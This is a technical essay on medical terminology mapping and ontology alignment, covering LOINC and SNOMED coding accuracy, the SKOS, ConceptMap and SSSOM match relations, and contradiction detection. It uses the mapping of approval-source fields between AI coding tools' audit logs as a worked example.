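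When a laboratory's code doesn't match the manufacturer's, the laboratory may still be right, because the manufacturer's code could be wrong or the laboratory might run the test on a different specimen. Even a match can lose information. One centre used the general blood glucose code for a test it called "Glucose, pregnancy screen", and Cholan and colleagues counted it as a match. In the usual US screen, a woman drinks a glucose solution and gives blood an hour later. A result of 128 mg/dL would normally be fine in that screen but would suggest diabetes after an overnight fast, and the general code doesn't show which test was done.

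Other surveys measure how much coding laboratories have completed, which is easier than checking whether it is correct. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* reports that mapping was about 82% complete across 53 Taiwanese hospitals, whether their own staff or a contractor did it. Mappings also need updating because LOINC replaces some codes. D'Amore and colleagues found a summary that used a superseded code for body mass index. Three of the 19 US centres surveyed in *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* said they did no routine updates.

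### Repairing codes automatically

A program can find some wrong codes by comparing each code with the unit of its result. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, tried this on 6.34 billion results that their employer, the data company ConcertAI, held for US cancer patients. At first, 73.1% of the results had the unit listed for their code in the company's table.

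The other 27% weren't all errors. About 7% of all results had no unit, and others had a unit that meant the same thing or that a program could convert, such as grams in place of milligrams. The program repairs a result in two steps:

1. If the unit doesn't fit the code but fits a related one, the program changes the code. For example, it gives a blood glucose result in mmol/L the code for moles.
2. It then converts, corrects or fills in the unit where necessary.

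The program makes a change only if the resulting number is plausible for that test. Suppose a blood glucose result arrives as 110 g/dL. Converting it to milligrams would give 110,000 mg/dL, which is impossible, so the program assumes that someone left out the "m" and records 110 mg/dL.

After the repairs, 99.7% of results had the expected unit, but that figure measures agreement with the company's own table, not with the laboratories' original reports. A urine glucose of 90 mg/dL miscoded as blood glucose would pass, because both the unit and the number are plausible for blood. The table's plausible range for blood glucose is 40 to 400 mg/dL. A true result of 450 that lacked a unit would therefore not be given one, so repairs may be least complete for the sickest patients.

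The program keeps the previous code and unit with every change, so a user can reverse a bad repair.

### Two forms for breast cancer

Pathologists often report on a tumour by filling in a form with set questions and answers. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* (Rossander, Wetterbro and Karlsson, 2026) compared an international form for breast cancer with a Swedish one. The designers of both forms had attached SNOMED CT codes to the questions and answers, a practice called terminology binding. In principle, a program could use those codes to move a report from one form to the other.

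A clinician paired the questions and answers that a doctor would use to convey the same information, and two informatics specialists checked the pairs. The study then examined whether a program could convert one member of a pair into the other using only the SNOMED codes and the rest of the form as context.

| Result | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same code | 51 | The question about tumour grade |
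| Different codes, fully convertible | 2 | "Skin of breast" and "skin" |
| Different codes, partly convertible | 6 | One code specifies a primary malignant tumour and the other doesn't |
| Not convertible | 14 | "Not recorded" and "operation on breast" |

A program could therefore exchange 53 of the 73 pairs (73%) with their meaning intact. In 51 of these, the designers had chosen the same code. The other two had different codes, but the program could convert them using relationships recorded in SNOMED CT. For example, it can convert "skin" to "skin of breast" because SNOMED CT records that skin of breast is a kind of skin, and the Swedish form concerns only breast cancer. These relationships were not enough to convert the remaining 20 pairs with different codes.

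They did so for 46 of the 55 answers but only five of the 18 questions. This is a weakness because an answer such as "present" is of little use unless both systems link it to the same question.

The "not recorded" failure comes from a question about which operation the patient had. Each form lists several operations, followed by an option for when none fits. On the international form, that option is "Not specified", coded in SNOMED as "Not recorded". On the Swedish form, it is "Other breast surgery", coded as "Operation on breast", a general term that covers the specific operations.

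A search for everyone who has had breast surgery would find the Swedish patients, because their code belongs to the same branch of SNOMED CT as the specific operations. It would miss the patients whose form has "Not recorded", who may have had the same operation. Converting the codes doesn't solve this, because changing "Operation on breast" to "Not recorded" erases a known fact, and the reverse change adds a fact that the code didn't contain. Sweden recommends the more general term for such options, but there appears to be no international advice.

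The two options may also differ in meaning. A pathologist might choose "Other breast surgery" when they know the patient had an unusual operation, and "Not specified" when they don't know which operation it was. Rossander and colleagues acknowledge that "other" is ambiguous but judge that doctors would choose the two options in the same situation. If that judgment is wrong, the different codes are correct and the pair shouldn't count as a failure.

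The same doubt applies to "No residual invasive carcinoma" on the international form, which the authors paired with "Other benign finding" on the Swedish one. The international code means "not seen", so the specimen may still contain cancer that nobody found, whereas the codes the Swedish designers were considering mean that the tissue is normal or benign. The authors attribute this difference partly to legal differences between Sweden and the US. The international wording could also describe a specimen with non-invasive cancer, which is not benign.

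Other failures are much easier to fix. The international form uses SNOMED codes for tumour grades 1, 2 and 3, and the Swedish form uses plain numbers. SNOMED CT can't convert between them, but a programmer could write the rule in minutes, which would raise the total from 53 pairs to 56. Another pair failed because SNOMED CT has separate codes for "Cannot be determined" and "Indeterminate", and there is little to help a designer choose between them.

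The 73% figure covers the kinds of entry on two unfinished forms. Rossander and colleagues counted each repeated answer, such as "not seen", only once and used no patients' reports, so the share of real reports that would transfer correctly could be higher or lower.

### When several people map the same term

How often mappers disagree depends partly on whether they work separately. *Mapping Hungarian procedure codes to SNOMED CT* (Mészáros, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) describes how 25 medical professionals mapped 4,661 Hungarian codes. For 431 of those codes, people from two or three specialties each made their own mapping. They chose the same target for 60% of the 431, different targets with an equivalent meaning for 34%, and targets with different meanings for 6%.

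Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, report disagreement on only 0.3% to 1.3% of terms at a Korean cancer centre. But the mappers reviewed each other's finished work, and a reviewer who sees a reasonable answer may accept it without thinking of another. They also had detailed rules for choosing between valid options, which probably reduced disagreement.

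Meaning can be lost even when people agree on which code to use. More than 40% of the Korean centre's imaging and radiotherapy terms had only a broader match in SNOMED CT, so even a careful choice lost detail. In Hungary, eight codes for widening different heart arteries all became "coronary angioplasty", which merged distinct values into one.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The same data can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose two hospitals exchange glucose results, and the manufacturer's file lists code 2339-0 for the blood test and 2350-7 for the urine test.

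| Case | Same label? (Bernstam and colleagues) | Manufacturer's code? (Cholan and colleagues) | Expected unit? (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test with code 2339-0, in mg/dL; one hospital calls it "GLU" and the other "Glucose" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Urine test with code 2339-0, in mg/dL; both call it "Glucose" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blood test with code 2339-0 and no unit; both call it "Glucose" | Yes | Yes | No |

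The first case is harmless but fails the test that sounds strictest. The second is the most dangerous but passes two of the three tests. We therefore can't conclude from the scores of 22%, 59% and 73% that laboratories code better than cancer clinics label, or that pathology forms are the most reliable.

### What software could detect

A program can catch an error if something else in the record conflicts with it and the program has a rule for noticing.

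| Error | What would detect it |
|---|---|
| "UNC" in place of "UNK", the value for "unknown" | A list of permitted values; the official validator caught this |
| Penicillin's code beside the name "codeine" | Looking up the code's official name |
| Glucose in mmol/L with the code for mg/dL | A table of units for each code |
| Urine glucose with the code for blood | Comparing the code with the specimen, if the record includes it |
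| "Cystectomy" mapped to the wrong operation | Someone who knows which specialty uses the code |
| "Histologic type" translated into Swedish as "histological grade" | Someone who knows both languages and the difference between a tumour's type and its grade |

Errors in published papers on LOINC show which mistakes these checks can catch. The last digit of a LOINC code is a check digit, calculated from the others to catch typing mistakes. Cholan and colleagues print 82190-0 for one herpes virus and 82190-8 for another. The codes differ only in the check digit, so at least one is invalid, and a program would reject it immediately. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson print 26515-7, the code for a platelet count, beside glucose as well. That code has a correct check digit, so a program would find the mistake only by looking up the code's name.

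A person can use context to interpret an ambiguous term. The Hungarian list gave no definition of "cystectomy", which can mean removing a cyst or removing the bladder. The mappers chose cyst removal because a neighbouring code was for a root canal filling and other codes already covered the bladder.

D'Amore and colleagues also thought that a person had to check whether a coded dose contradicted the text beside it. That was true in 2014, but a language model could now make many of those comparisons. A model still couldn't tell what "Not specified" means on the international pathology form, because the record doesn't contain the answer. Someone would have to ask pathologists in which cases they choose it.

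## Mapping files that state how exact each match is

Readers can see the loss of detail at the Korean cancer centre because the mappers recorded how well each term fitted its SNOMED CT code. Many mappings don't record this. In the email example, a rule changed "granted" to approved=true, and nobody reading the output could tell whether the rule's author thought the two meant the same thing.

A match relation is a label for how a source term fits its target: equivalent, narrower, broader or only related. The public formats SKOS, ConceptMap and SSSOM let mappers publish these labels for others to inspect.

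### The five SKOS relations

SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System) is a web standard for describing thesauri and other lists of terms. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines five relations between terms in different lists:

| Relation | Meaning of "A has this relation to B" | Example of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | People can very probably swap A and B in a wide range of searches | "User clicked Yes" and "User chose Yes" |
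| closeMatch | People can swap A and B in some searches | "Yes for this session" and "Yes for one hour" |
| broadMatch | B is broader than A | "A person approved" and "approved" |
| narrowMatch | B is narrower than A | "Approved" and "a person approved" |
| relatedMatch | A and B have a connection, but neither is a kind of the other | "Approval" and "approval prompt" |

Even an exact match in SKOS only means that two terms work equally well for searching. Someone searching for approved emails might accept both confirmations and grants, but only a grant satisfied policy P-7. A mapper who labels two approval values as exact therefore needs to record which audit question the label applies to.

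SKOS also has no fields for who made a match or how sure they were, a gap that SSSOM fills.

### ConceptMap and its direction labels

HL7, a standards body for health data, publishes FHIR, a format for exchanging health records. A ConceptMap is FHIR's file for mappings between codes. HL7's *Resource ConceptMap*, which describes release 5, lists five relationships that a mapping can use: `equivalent`, `source-is-narrower-than-target`, `source-is-broader-than-target`, `related-to` and `not-related-to`. `related-to` means the exact relationship is unknown, according to HL7's *ConceptMapRelationship* (2023).

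Release 4 used shorter names that were easy to read backwards. It labeled a row from "a person approved" to "approved" as `wider`, meaning that the target was wider, but someone reading from left to right could think the source was. Release 5 calls the same relationship `source-is-narrower-than-target`.

According to its notes on the redesign, HL7 renamed the field from "equivalence" to "relationship" "for clarity" and simplified the set of codes. The notes don't mention confusion about direction, but the new code names make the direction explicit. HL7's *CodeSystem concept-map-relationship* (2025), part of the ballot text for release 6, keeps those names.

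The change of names needed a mapping of its own. HL7's *ConceptMap ConceptMap4to5 ConceptMapRelationship*, a development version, converts the old labels to the new ones, and HL7's *ConceptMap*, from a release that HL7 has since replaced, converts them back:

| Release 4 label | Release 5 label | Converted back to release 4 |
|---|---|---|
| `equal` | `equivalent` | `equivalent` |
| `equivalent` | `equivalent` | `equivalent` |
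| `inexact` | `related-to` | `relatedto` |
| `wider` | `source-is-narrower-than-target` | `wider` |

Converting to release 5 and back loses `equal` and `inexact`, because release 5 merges each with another value. HL7 also labels these conversions "is related to", which it defines as meaning that the exact relationship is unknown. It uses this label even for the conversion from `equivalent` to `equivalent`.

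### Codes with no match

A ConceptMap distinguishes three situations that a simpler mapping might leave blank:

| Entry in the map | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `noMap` is true | The target list has no code for this source code |
| No target, and `noMap` isn't true | The map has no answer, so its default applies if it has one |
| A target with the label `not-related-to` | This target is wrong, but another may fit |

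The `unmapped` setting controls what happens to codes the mapping doesn't list. It can keep the original code, substitute a fixed code or send the software to another map. A fixed code is risky for approvals. Suppose a mapping lists all of today's approval sources and uses `config` for anything else. If a vendor later adds a source for approvals by a model, those approvals will all be labeled `config`, which looks normal. Keeping the original code would leave an unfamiliar value that an analyst could notice.

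HL7 requires a comment when the source is broader than the target, unless the map is a draft. A row that maps "approved" to "a person approved" would need one, because the target adds a detail that the source lacks. A row that maps them the other way drops that detail and needs no comment, although an auditor may care about the detail just as much.

A mapper can also make a row depend on another field, for example by stating that the row applies only if the tool is a web search. HL7 also warns that a mapping made for one purpose may not suit another, and that nobody should assume it works in reverse.

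### Authors, reasons and confidence in SSSOM

An SSSOM (Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings) file is a table with one match per row. Each row normally requires a source term, a target term, a relation and a justification. The relation usually comes from SKOS. The justification records how the match was found, such as by manual review or by a program that compares names.

Here is how a mapper might record a match between a refusal in Claude Code and one in Codex. The values are invented, but SSSOM defines all the fields.

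| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `subject_id` | claude_code:user_reject |
| `predicate_id` | skos:exactMatch |
| `object_id` | codex:denied_by_user |
| `mapping_justification` | semapv:ManualMappingCuration |
| `author_id` | The mapper's personal identifier |
| `reviewer_id` | The reviewer's personal identifier |
| `confidence` | 0.8 |
| `subject_source_version` | 2.1.335 |
| `comment` | Interactive sessions only |

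Confidence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how sure someone is that the row is right, not how closely the terms match. One of SSSOM's examples maps "braeburn" to "apple (whole)" as a broad match with a confidence of 1.0, which means the mapper was certain that "apple (whole)" is the broader term.

A plainly wrong match can get a middling confidence score. SSSOM's *Confidence* describes a program that compared names and gave 0.65 to a supposed exact match between Rocky Mountain spotted fever and its vaccine. Software that estimates confidence should also treat a missing score as 1.0, so a file with an empty confidence column looks more certain than one with the scores filled in.

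A reviewer can add an agreement score from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right). SSSOM suggests one way to combine the author's confidence c with the reviewer's agreement r:

combined confidence = (1 − |r|) × c + |r| × (r + 1) / 2

If a reviewer gives the vaccine match a score of −0.99, its confidence falls from 0.65 to about 0.01. A score of 0 leaves it unchanged. Oddly, the formula can lower confidence even when a reviewer mildly agrees with a match. For example, a score of 0.5 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.85.

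Match scores from different sources may not be comparable. In a GitHub discussion of SSSOM, one contributor argued that a score from a name-matching program means something different from a score given by a human curator. A more reliable figure is the share of matches found to be correct when checking a random sample of at least 50 to 100.

SSSOM has better fields than ConceptMap for recording each row's author and confidence, but ConceptMap is better for recording conditions. SSSOM has no standard field for a condition like "this row applies only in interactive sessions", so the condition is in a comment in the example, and a program would probably ignore it. A mapper could define an extra field, but other people's software might not use it.

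### How relations combine

When a record goes through several translations, an auditor needs to know how the last value relates to the first. The auditor can work this out by treating each value as the set of events it covers. "Equivalent" means the two sets are the same, and "broader" means the target's set contains the source's.

| First translation | Second translation | Last value compared with the first |
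|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Equivalent | Broader | Broader |
| Broader | Broader | Broader |
| Broader | Narrower | Nothing guaranteed |
| Narrower | Broader | Some overlap, but nothing more |
| Close | Close | Nothing guaranteed |

In the second row, A and B are the same set and C contains B, so C must contain A. In the fourth row, B contains both A and C, but A and C could be the same, overlap or have nothing in common. For example, "approved" contains both "a person approved" and "a model approved", which don't overlap. The fifth row assumes that B covers at least one event, which A and C must then share.

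SKOS itself supports fewer of these conclusions. W3C lets software chain exact matches, but an exact match followed by a broad match doesn't formally give a broad match. Two broad matches in a row give only a weaker hierarchical link. W3C doesn't let software chain close matches, to avoid "compound errors".

SSSOM's *Applying Chaining Rules* goes further than SKOS by letting tools chain broad matches and combine them with exact ones. It calls chaining broad matches "a reasonable default" that will nearly always hold. For approval values, the rules in the table always hold if mappers use "equivalent" only for values that cover the same events. The rules can fail if mappers also use it for values that are just similar enough for a search.

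Here is what happens to one Codex approval in three translations. The collector, database and report are invented.

| Stop | Value | Relation to the previous value | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex log | `automated_reviewer` | | |
| Collector | `model_review` | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Security database | approved=true | Broader | Broader |
| Auditor's report | "A person approved" | Narrower | Nothing guaranteed |

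The report is false even though every label in the third column is correct. Someone who checked only the last translation would see a narrower match, which could be right for some events. Combining the relations shows that the report's value has no guaranteed connection to the log's. A program could combine them and print "approved" instead.

A program can also combine existing matches and add the results to the mapping file as new rows. SSSOM's *Inference* requires these rows to have their own type of justification, and the `derived_from` field can point to the rows they came from. If someone later corrects one of the original rows, that field shows which conclusions to check again.

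Weber (2024), in *Die Auswirkungen von Primärdatenqualität und -interoperabilität auf Analysen von Real-World-Daten*, a discussion of European health data, warns that translating codes into and then out of a shared vocabulary can lose more detail than mapping directly between two countries' codes. Codes for removing an appendix differ in whether they specify the surgical route or whether the operation was an emergency, and each translation can drop a different detail. But Weber accepts that a shared vocabulary may be the only practical choice when there are many code systems. Ten systems would need 90 one-way mappings between them, compared with 20 to and from a shared vocabulary.

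### Claude Code's approval sources in Codex's terms

The mapping below covers Claude Code's six approval sources. Codex splits the same information between a decision and a source, so most targets are pairs. The relation describes Codex's value, so "broader" means Codex's value covers more than Claude Code's.

| Claude Code source | Codex decision and source | Relation | Reason | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
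| `config` | Any decision, with `config` or `automated_reviewer` | Narrower in either case | Covers decisions by settings and by auto mode's classifier | Needs the cause of the decision, which isn't in the event |
| `hook` | None | No match | Codex has no known source for decisions by attached code | Check again if Codex adds sources |
| `user_permanent` | `user`, with no decision | Broader | A person answered, but no Codex decision is for a permission that outlasts the session | Interactive session |
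| `user_temporary` | `approved` or `approved_for_session`, with `user` | Narrower in either case | Covers a one-time yes and some session-long ones | Needs the option the person chose, which isn't in the event |
| `user_abort` | `abort`, with `user` | Related | The names are similar, but the exact relationship is unknown | Compare the two in test sessions |
| `user_reject` | `denied`, with `user` | Equivalent | A person said no | Interactive session, version 2.1.216 or later |

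These rows rely on the two companies' descriptions of their values, so anyone who wants to use them should first test them on both products. Only one of the six rows is an equivalent match, and that match is conditional.

The condition "interactive session" matters because SDK and headless sessions also use the "user_" values when no person has just answered. A company could have its launch script record the session type in a custom attribute, since Anthropic lets administrators define attributes that Claude Code attaches to every event.

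`user_temporary` has no single equivalent. A mapper that always chooses `approved` will make some session-long permissions look like permission for one action, and one that always chooses `approved_for_session` will do the reverse.

The tool's name can resolve some of these cases. Anthropic's definition includes session-long answers only for prompts about editing or reading files. A `user_temporary` event for a web search in an interactive session should therefore be a one-time yes, equivalent to `approved` with `user`. A ConceptMap could include that condition. For a file edit, the mapper could write only `user` and leave the decision blank. The translated record would then show that a person answered but not how long the permission lasted.

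Claude Code's `config` is harder to translate because it covers decisions by both settings and the classifier, and the event has no field that shows which one made the decision. A ConceptMap could have a separate row for each cause, but HL7 specifies that such a row applies only if the software can find the field it depends on, so neither row would ever apply. The company would do better to keep the original value and mark it as Claude Code's. Codex also has a value named `config`, but translating to it would make the classifier's approvals look like saved settings to an auditor.

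### Whether mappers choose the same labels

People often disagree about whether two terms match. Tordai, van Ossenbruggen and colleagues, in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, ran three experiments in which five people judged proposed matches and explained their decisions aloud. Agreement was low in all three.

Two later medical studies found much better agreement. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce. For *Evaluating MedDRA-to-ICD terminology mappings*, two people compared 1,804 pairs of terms from a vocabulary for drug side effects and a classification of diseases. A large medical database had already matched the pairs. Their kappa was 0.80, and after discussion they agreed on every label:

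| Side-effect term compared with disease term | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 928 (51%) |
| Broader | 760 (42%) |
| Narrower | 68 (4%) |
| Partial overlap | 48 (3%) |

Almost half of the existing matches were therefore not exact. SKOS also has no specific relation for partial overlap, so one mapper might call those 48 pairs close and another might call them related.

The other study, *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, reports a kappa of 0.87 for two people who mapped 827 terms and disagreed on 139. Both accepted all 522 matches found by a program, so they must have disagreed on about 46% of the other 305 terms. Including the program's matches makes overall agreement higher than agreement on the terms that needed judgment. Approval values are more like the terms that needed judgment, since even the same word can have different meanings in two products.

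Official advice on labels is also inconsistent. SSSOM's *How to pick the right mapping predicates* calls "close" a "hazy category" to avoid in practice. ADL's *Properties for relating terms between different vocabularies*, which gives guidance for a format that records what learners do, recommends trying very hard not to use the exact match and usually prefers the close one. Two careful people following different guides could label the same pair differently.

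SSSOM's own guide also lets the label depend on the purpose. If two terms are roughly the same, the mapper calls them exact when the difference is small enough for the intended use and close when it isn't. That works for one project, but it can mislead an auditor who reuses a mapping made for search. Agreement among mappers should improve if they first settle the audit question and then test each pair against it, as with the preservation test.

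### When software ignores the labels

Careful labels are arguably wasted if software only looks up the target value, and SSSOM's guide partly supports this objection. Its contributors have no experience with programs that reason from SKOS relations and don't know whether any exist. They also report that simple merging is still common, where a program combines terms with exact matches into one and moves all their data to it. A single wrong "exact" label could then merge a person's approvals with a model's.

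Some mappings have no useful labels. In lmodel's edition of OCSF, the mapping table for the AI profile contains only the profile's own name, listed twice. Other publishers do label their matches. The Publications Office of the EU, for instance, offers downloadable files that use all five SKOS relations to link its lists of terms to other vocabularies.

HL7 marks the relationship field in a ConceptMap as one that changes the meaning of other fields, so a program that reads the target code and skips the relationship misreads the row. But the relationship is stored in the mapping file, not in the records that the mapping produces. Once a collector has written approved=true, the next program can't tell whether that was an exact match or a broader one unless the record identifies the mapping and its version.

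A company can set its own collector to write a target value only when the relation is labeled equivalent or broader, and to keep the source value otherwise. For `user_temporary` on a file edit, the collector would write `user` without a decision. A broader value can omit detail the auditor needs, but it doesn't add a claim the source didn't support.

Labelling approval values also takes little time. According to an estimate in SSSOM's guide, careful manual work takes 10 to 30 minutes per match, so the six Claude Code sources would take one to three hours, plus any test sessions. At the same rate, the 827 medical terms would take at least 137 hours.

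## Ontology alignment and the detection of contradictory mappings

One person can map six approval values in an afternoon, but large vocabularies need software. *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2011) used an edition of SNOMED CT with about 305,000 terms and a US National Cancer Institute (NCI) thesaurus with 79,000, which makes about 24 billion possible pairs.

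Ontology alignment programs, or matchers, search for corresponding terms in different ontologies. An ontology is a vocabulary with rules that software can reason with, such as "every lung is an organ" or "no person is a program". A program called a reasoner works out what follows from these rules. It can sometimes prove that two matches can't both be right, using only the rules and the matches themselves.

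### How a matcher finds its matches

Matchers differ in detail, but most do four things:

1. They compare names and synonyms. "Alveolus epithelium" and "Alveolar_Epithelium" are easy to pair. "Myocardium" and "Cardiac Muscle Tissue" are the same muscle but share no words, so the matcher needs a list of synonyms or some other clue.
2. They compare structure. If the broader and narrower terms around two candidates also match, the candidates are more likely to belong together.
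3. They give each candidate a score, usually between 0 and 1, and discard the low ones.
4. They look for candidates that conflict with each other and remove some of them. Many matchers skip this step.

Some matchers also compare the individual things each vocabulary puts in a category, according to *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a paper on comparing formal versions of laws.

Strict filtering removes correct matches along with incorrect ones. In *Open Ontologies*, Rovai (2026) cut 12,557 candidate matches between mouse and human anatomy to 1,154. About 96% of those were correct, but they included only 73% of all the correct matches.

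### Precision, recall and F-measure

Those two percentages are precision and recall. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct. Recall is the share of correct matches that the program proposed. The F-measure combines them and is low if either one is low:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers on shared tasks since 2004. For its mouse and human anatomy task, people compiled a reference list of 1,516 correct matches. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that a matcher called Matcha proposed 1,485 matches, of which about 1,412 were on the list.

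| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1,412 / 1,485 | 0.951 |
| Recall | 1,412 / 1,516 | 0.931 |
| F-measure | 2 × 0.951 × 0.931 / (0.951 + 0.931) | 0.941 |

Matcha therefore made about 73 wrong matches and missed about 104. Its F-measure was the highest of the campaign on this task, but well over half of the correct matches require no understanding of anatomy, since a program that paired only identical names had a recall of 0.622. Matcha's recall on the remaining correct matches was 0.82.

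The F-measure also counts a wrong match and a missed one as equally bad. For approval records, a wrong match is worse because it is harder to notice. A variant called F0.5 gives precision more weight, which can change the ranking. On OAEI's task about organising conferences, the matcher ALIN led with an ordinary F-measure of 0.65, ahead of LogMap's 0.64. By F0.5, LogMap scored 0.71 and ALIN 0.63.

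### A contradiction between two kinds of approver

Suppose one vocabulary has the classes (categories) "human approver" and "automated reviewer" and declares them disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. A second vocabulary has a single class, "reviewer". A matcher proposes that "human approver" and "automated reviewer" are each equivalent to "reviewer". Either match might look reasonable to someone checking them one at a time.

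A reasoner that loads both vocabularies and both matches can go through this argument:

1. Every human approver is a reviewer, by the first match.
2. Every reviewer is an automated reviewer, by the second match.
3. So every human approver is an automated reviewer.
4. Nothing can be both, so there can't be any human approvers.

The same argument rules out automated reviewers and reviewers. Logicians call a class that can't have any members unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable class is a warning that something is wrong in the matches or the vocabularies, but it doesn't identify the mistake. Someone still has to choose a repair:

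| Repair | Contradiction gone? | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the match for "human approver" | Yes | Everyone in the "reviewer" class counts as a program |
| Delete the match for "automated reviewer" | Yes | Every program in the "reviewer" class counts as a person |
| Make only "automated reviewer" narrower than "reviewer" | No | Automated reviewers would still be a kind of human approver |
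| Make both narrower than "reviewer" | Yes | Both become "reviewer", and the difference disappears |
| Divide "reviewer" into two classes | Yes | The difference survives, if someone can sort the existing reviewers |
| Delete the disjointness rule | Yes | The two kinds of approver become the same class |

Four of these repairs pass the reasoner's consistency check but leave an auditor either unable to tell people from programs or sure of the wrong answer. Making both matches narrower is the best of the four because it adds nothing false. But the translated records would still fail the preservation test for "was the approver a person?", because logical consistency doesn't guarantee preservation.

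Automatic tools can choose whether to label a match equivalent or narrower. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) describes a method that uses a reasoner to check proposed matches for 13 pairs of ontologies. The method either keeps a match at its claimed strength or downgrades it, and the paper's evaluation counts how often each happens.

If the first vocabulary had not declared its two classes disjoint, steps 1 to 3 and their reverse would still hold. The reasoner would infer that "human approver" and "automated reviewer" are two names for the same class. It would report no contradiction, because OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, allows classes to overlap or be identical unless a rule forbids it.

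### The conservativity principle

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed a check that works without disjointness rules. Under their conservativity principle, a mapping should connect two vocabularies without creating new relations between terms within either one. The mapping in the approver example breaks this principle because it makes two kinds of approver equivalent, although the first vocabulary does not define them that way.

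The check takes little computation when every match is an equivalence. A program looks for two terms in one vocabulary that match the same term in the other, then uses a reasoner to check whether the two were already equivalent in the first vocabulary. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues used this method to find that SNOMED CT's "Joint structure" had matches to both "Joint" and "Set of joints" in the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA), two matches that together imply a joint is the same thing as a set of joints.

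New relations can also come from the other vocabulary's hierarchy, which this shortcut doesn't examine. Suppose a company's vocabulary has "approver" and "account holder" with no link between them, and a vendor's vocabulary has the same two terms but treats every account holder as an approver. If each term is matched to its namesake, combining the vocabularies makes everyone with an account at the company an approver. A disjointness rule couldn't prevent this, since some account holders do approve things.

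One objection to the principle is that a relation missing from a vocabulary isn't necessarily false. The vocabulary's designers may have forgotten to state that a session-long approval is a kind of approval, and a mapping that adds the missing link improves the vocabulary. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues accept that some new relations may be intended. After they removed every contradiction between FMA and SNOMED CT, the mapping still created 973 new relations among FMA's terms and 586 among SNOMED CT's, which people would have to review.

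Matchers that ignore the principle can also score well. On the conference task, ALIN's matches broke it 111 times and LogMap's 21 times, although their F-measures were almost the same. For audit records, it makes sense to have a person review each violation that affects an approval value rather than delete the match automatically.

### Contradictions in the UMLS mappings

Experts also make contradictory mappings. The UMLS Metathesaurus, a US government resource, links more than 100 medical vocabularies by giving terms with the same meaning the same identifier. Its makers use name-matching software and expert review. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues turned its 2009 links between three of the vocabularies into equivalence matches and checked them with a reasoner. Each vocabulary was free of contradictions on its own.

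| | FMA and NCI | FMA and SNOMED CT | SNOMED CT and NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 3,024 | 9,072 | 19,622 |
| Unsatisfiable classes after combining | 5,015 | 16,764 | 76,025 |
| Conflicts with the conservativity principle | 991 | 2,426 | 9,080 |
| Pairs of matches that contradict each other | 300 | 14,959 | 34,628 |
| Matches removed by the repair program | 570 (19%) | 4,077 (45%) | 13,358 (68%) |
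| Unsatisfiable classes left | 2 | 44 | 0 |

If a class can't have members, neither can any class beneath it. One bad match high in a hierarchy can therefore affect thousands of classes, so the second row is not a count of mistakes.

One contradiction involved lymphokines, a group of proteins. The UMLS linked "Protein" in FMA to "Protein" in NCI, and "Lymphokine" in FMA to "Therapeutic Lymphokine" in NCI. FMA classifies lymphokines as proteins, but NCI classifies therapeutic lymphokines as drugs and declares drugs and proteins disjoint, meaning nothing can be both. The second match equates a substance in the body with a medicine made from it, an error that is easy to miss when the names are so similar.

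The program estimated a confidence for each match from how well the neighbouring terms matched, and used it to decide which matches to remove. For example, the UMLS linked both "Upper Extremity" and "Arm" in NCI to both "Upper limb" and "Arm" in FMA. The program kept the links from "Upper Extremity" to "Upper limb" and from "Arm" to "Arm", and removed the other two.

That result looks right, but nobody had checked the repairs as a whole. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues call their automatic repair "rather aggressive" and planned to ask experts how many good matches it had removed. The 68% is therefore the share of UMLS links that the program removed to eliminate the conflicts, not the share that were wrong.

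Fixing the last two unsatisfiable classes between FMA and NCI by removing matches would have meant losing a correct one. NCI places the visceral pleura, the membrane around a lung, in both the lung and the thoracic cavity. FMA treats a lung as material and a cavity as immaterial, and nothing can be both. All three matches are correct, but "located in a cavity" means different things in the two vocabularies. Two vendors who define "approved" differently could have the same problem, and they would have to change a definition to solve it.

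### Biomedical scores and language models

OAEI's Bio-ML track covers diseases, body parts, drugs and tumours. Its 2025 campaign included several matchers built on language models. OAEI (2026) scheduled the next results for a workshop in late October 2026.

One of the 2025 entries, LogMapLLM, adds a language model to LogMap, an older matcher that uses names, structure and logical repair. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) describes how LogMap handles the clear cases itself and sends only the uncertain ones to the model. The model receives both names and a broader category for each, sometimes with synonyms, and must answer true or false to whether the two mean the same thing.

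Using a language model to judge mappings costs very little. Lushnei and colleagues paid between one and four cents per 1,000 questions for small commercial models, and up to 62 cents for the open models they rented. In an OAEI test, simulated users judged 1,164 anatomy matches for LogMap. A small commercial model could judge that many for less than five cents.

*LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores with and without the language model, here Google's Gemini 2.5. The last column shows the best F-measure among matchers that had no training examples from the task.

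| Vocabularies | LogMap: precision, recall | LogMapLLM: precision, recall | Best F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
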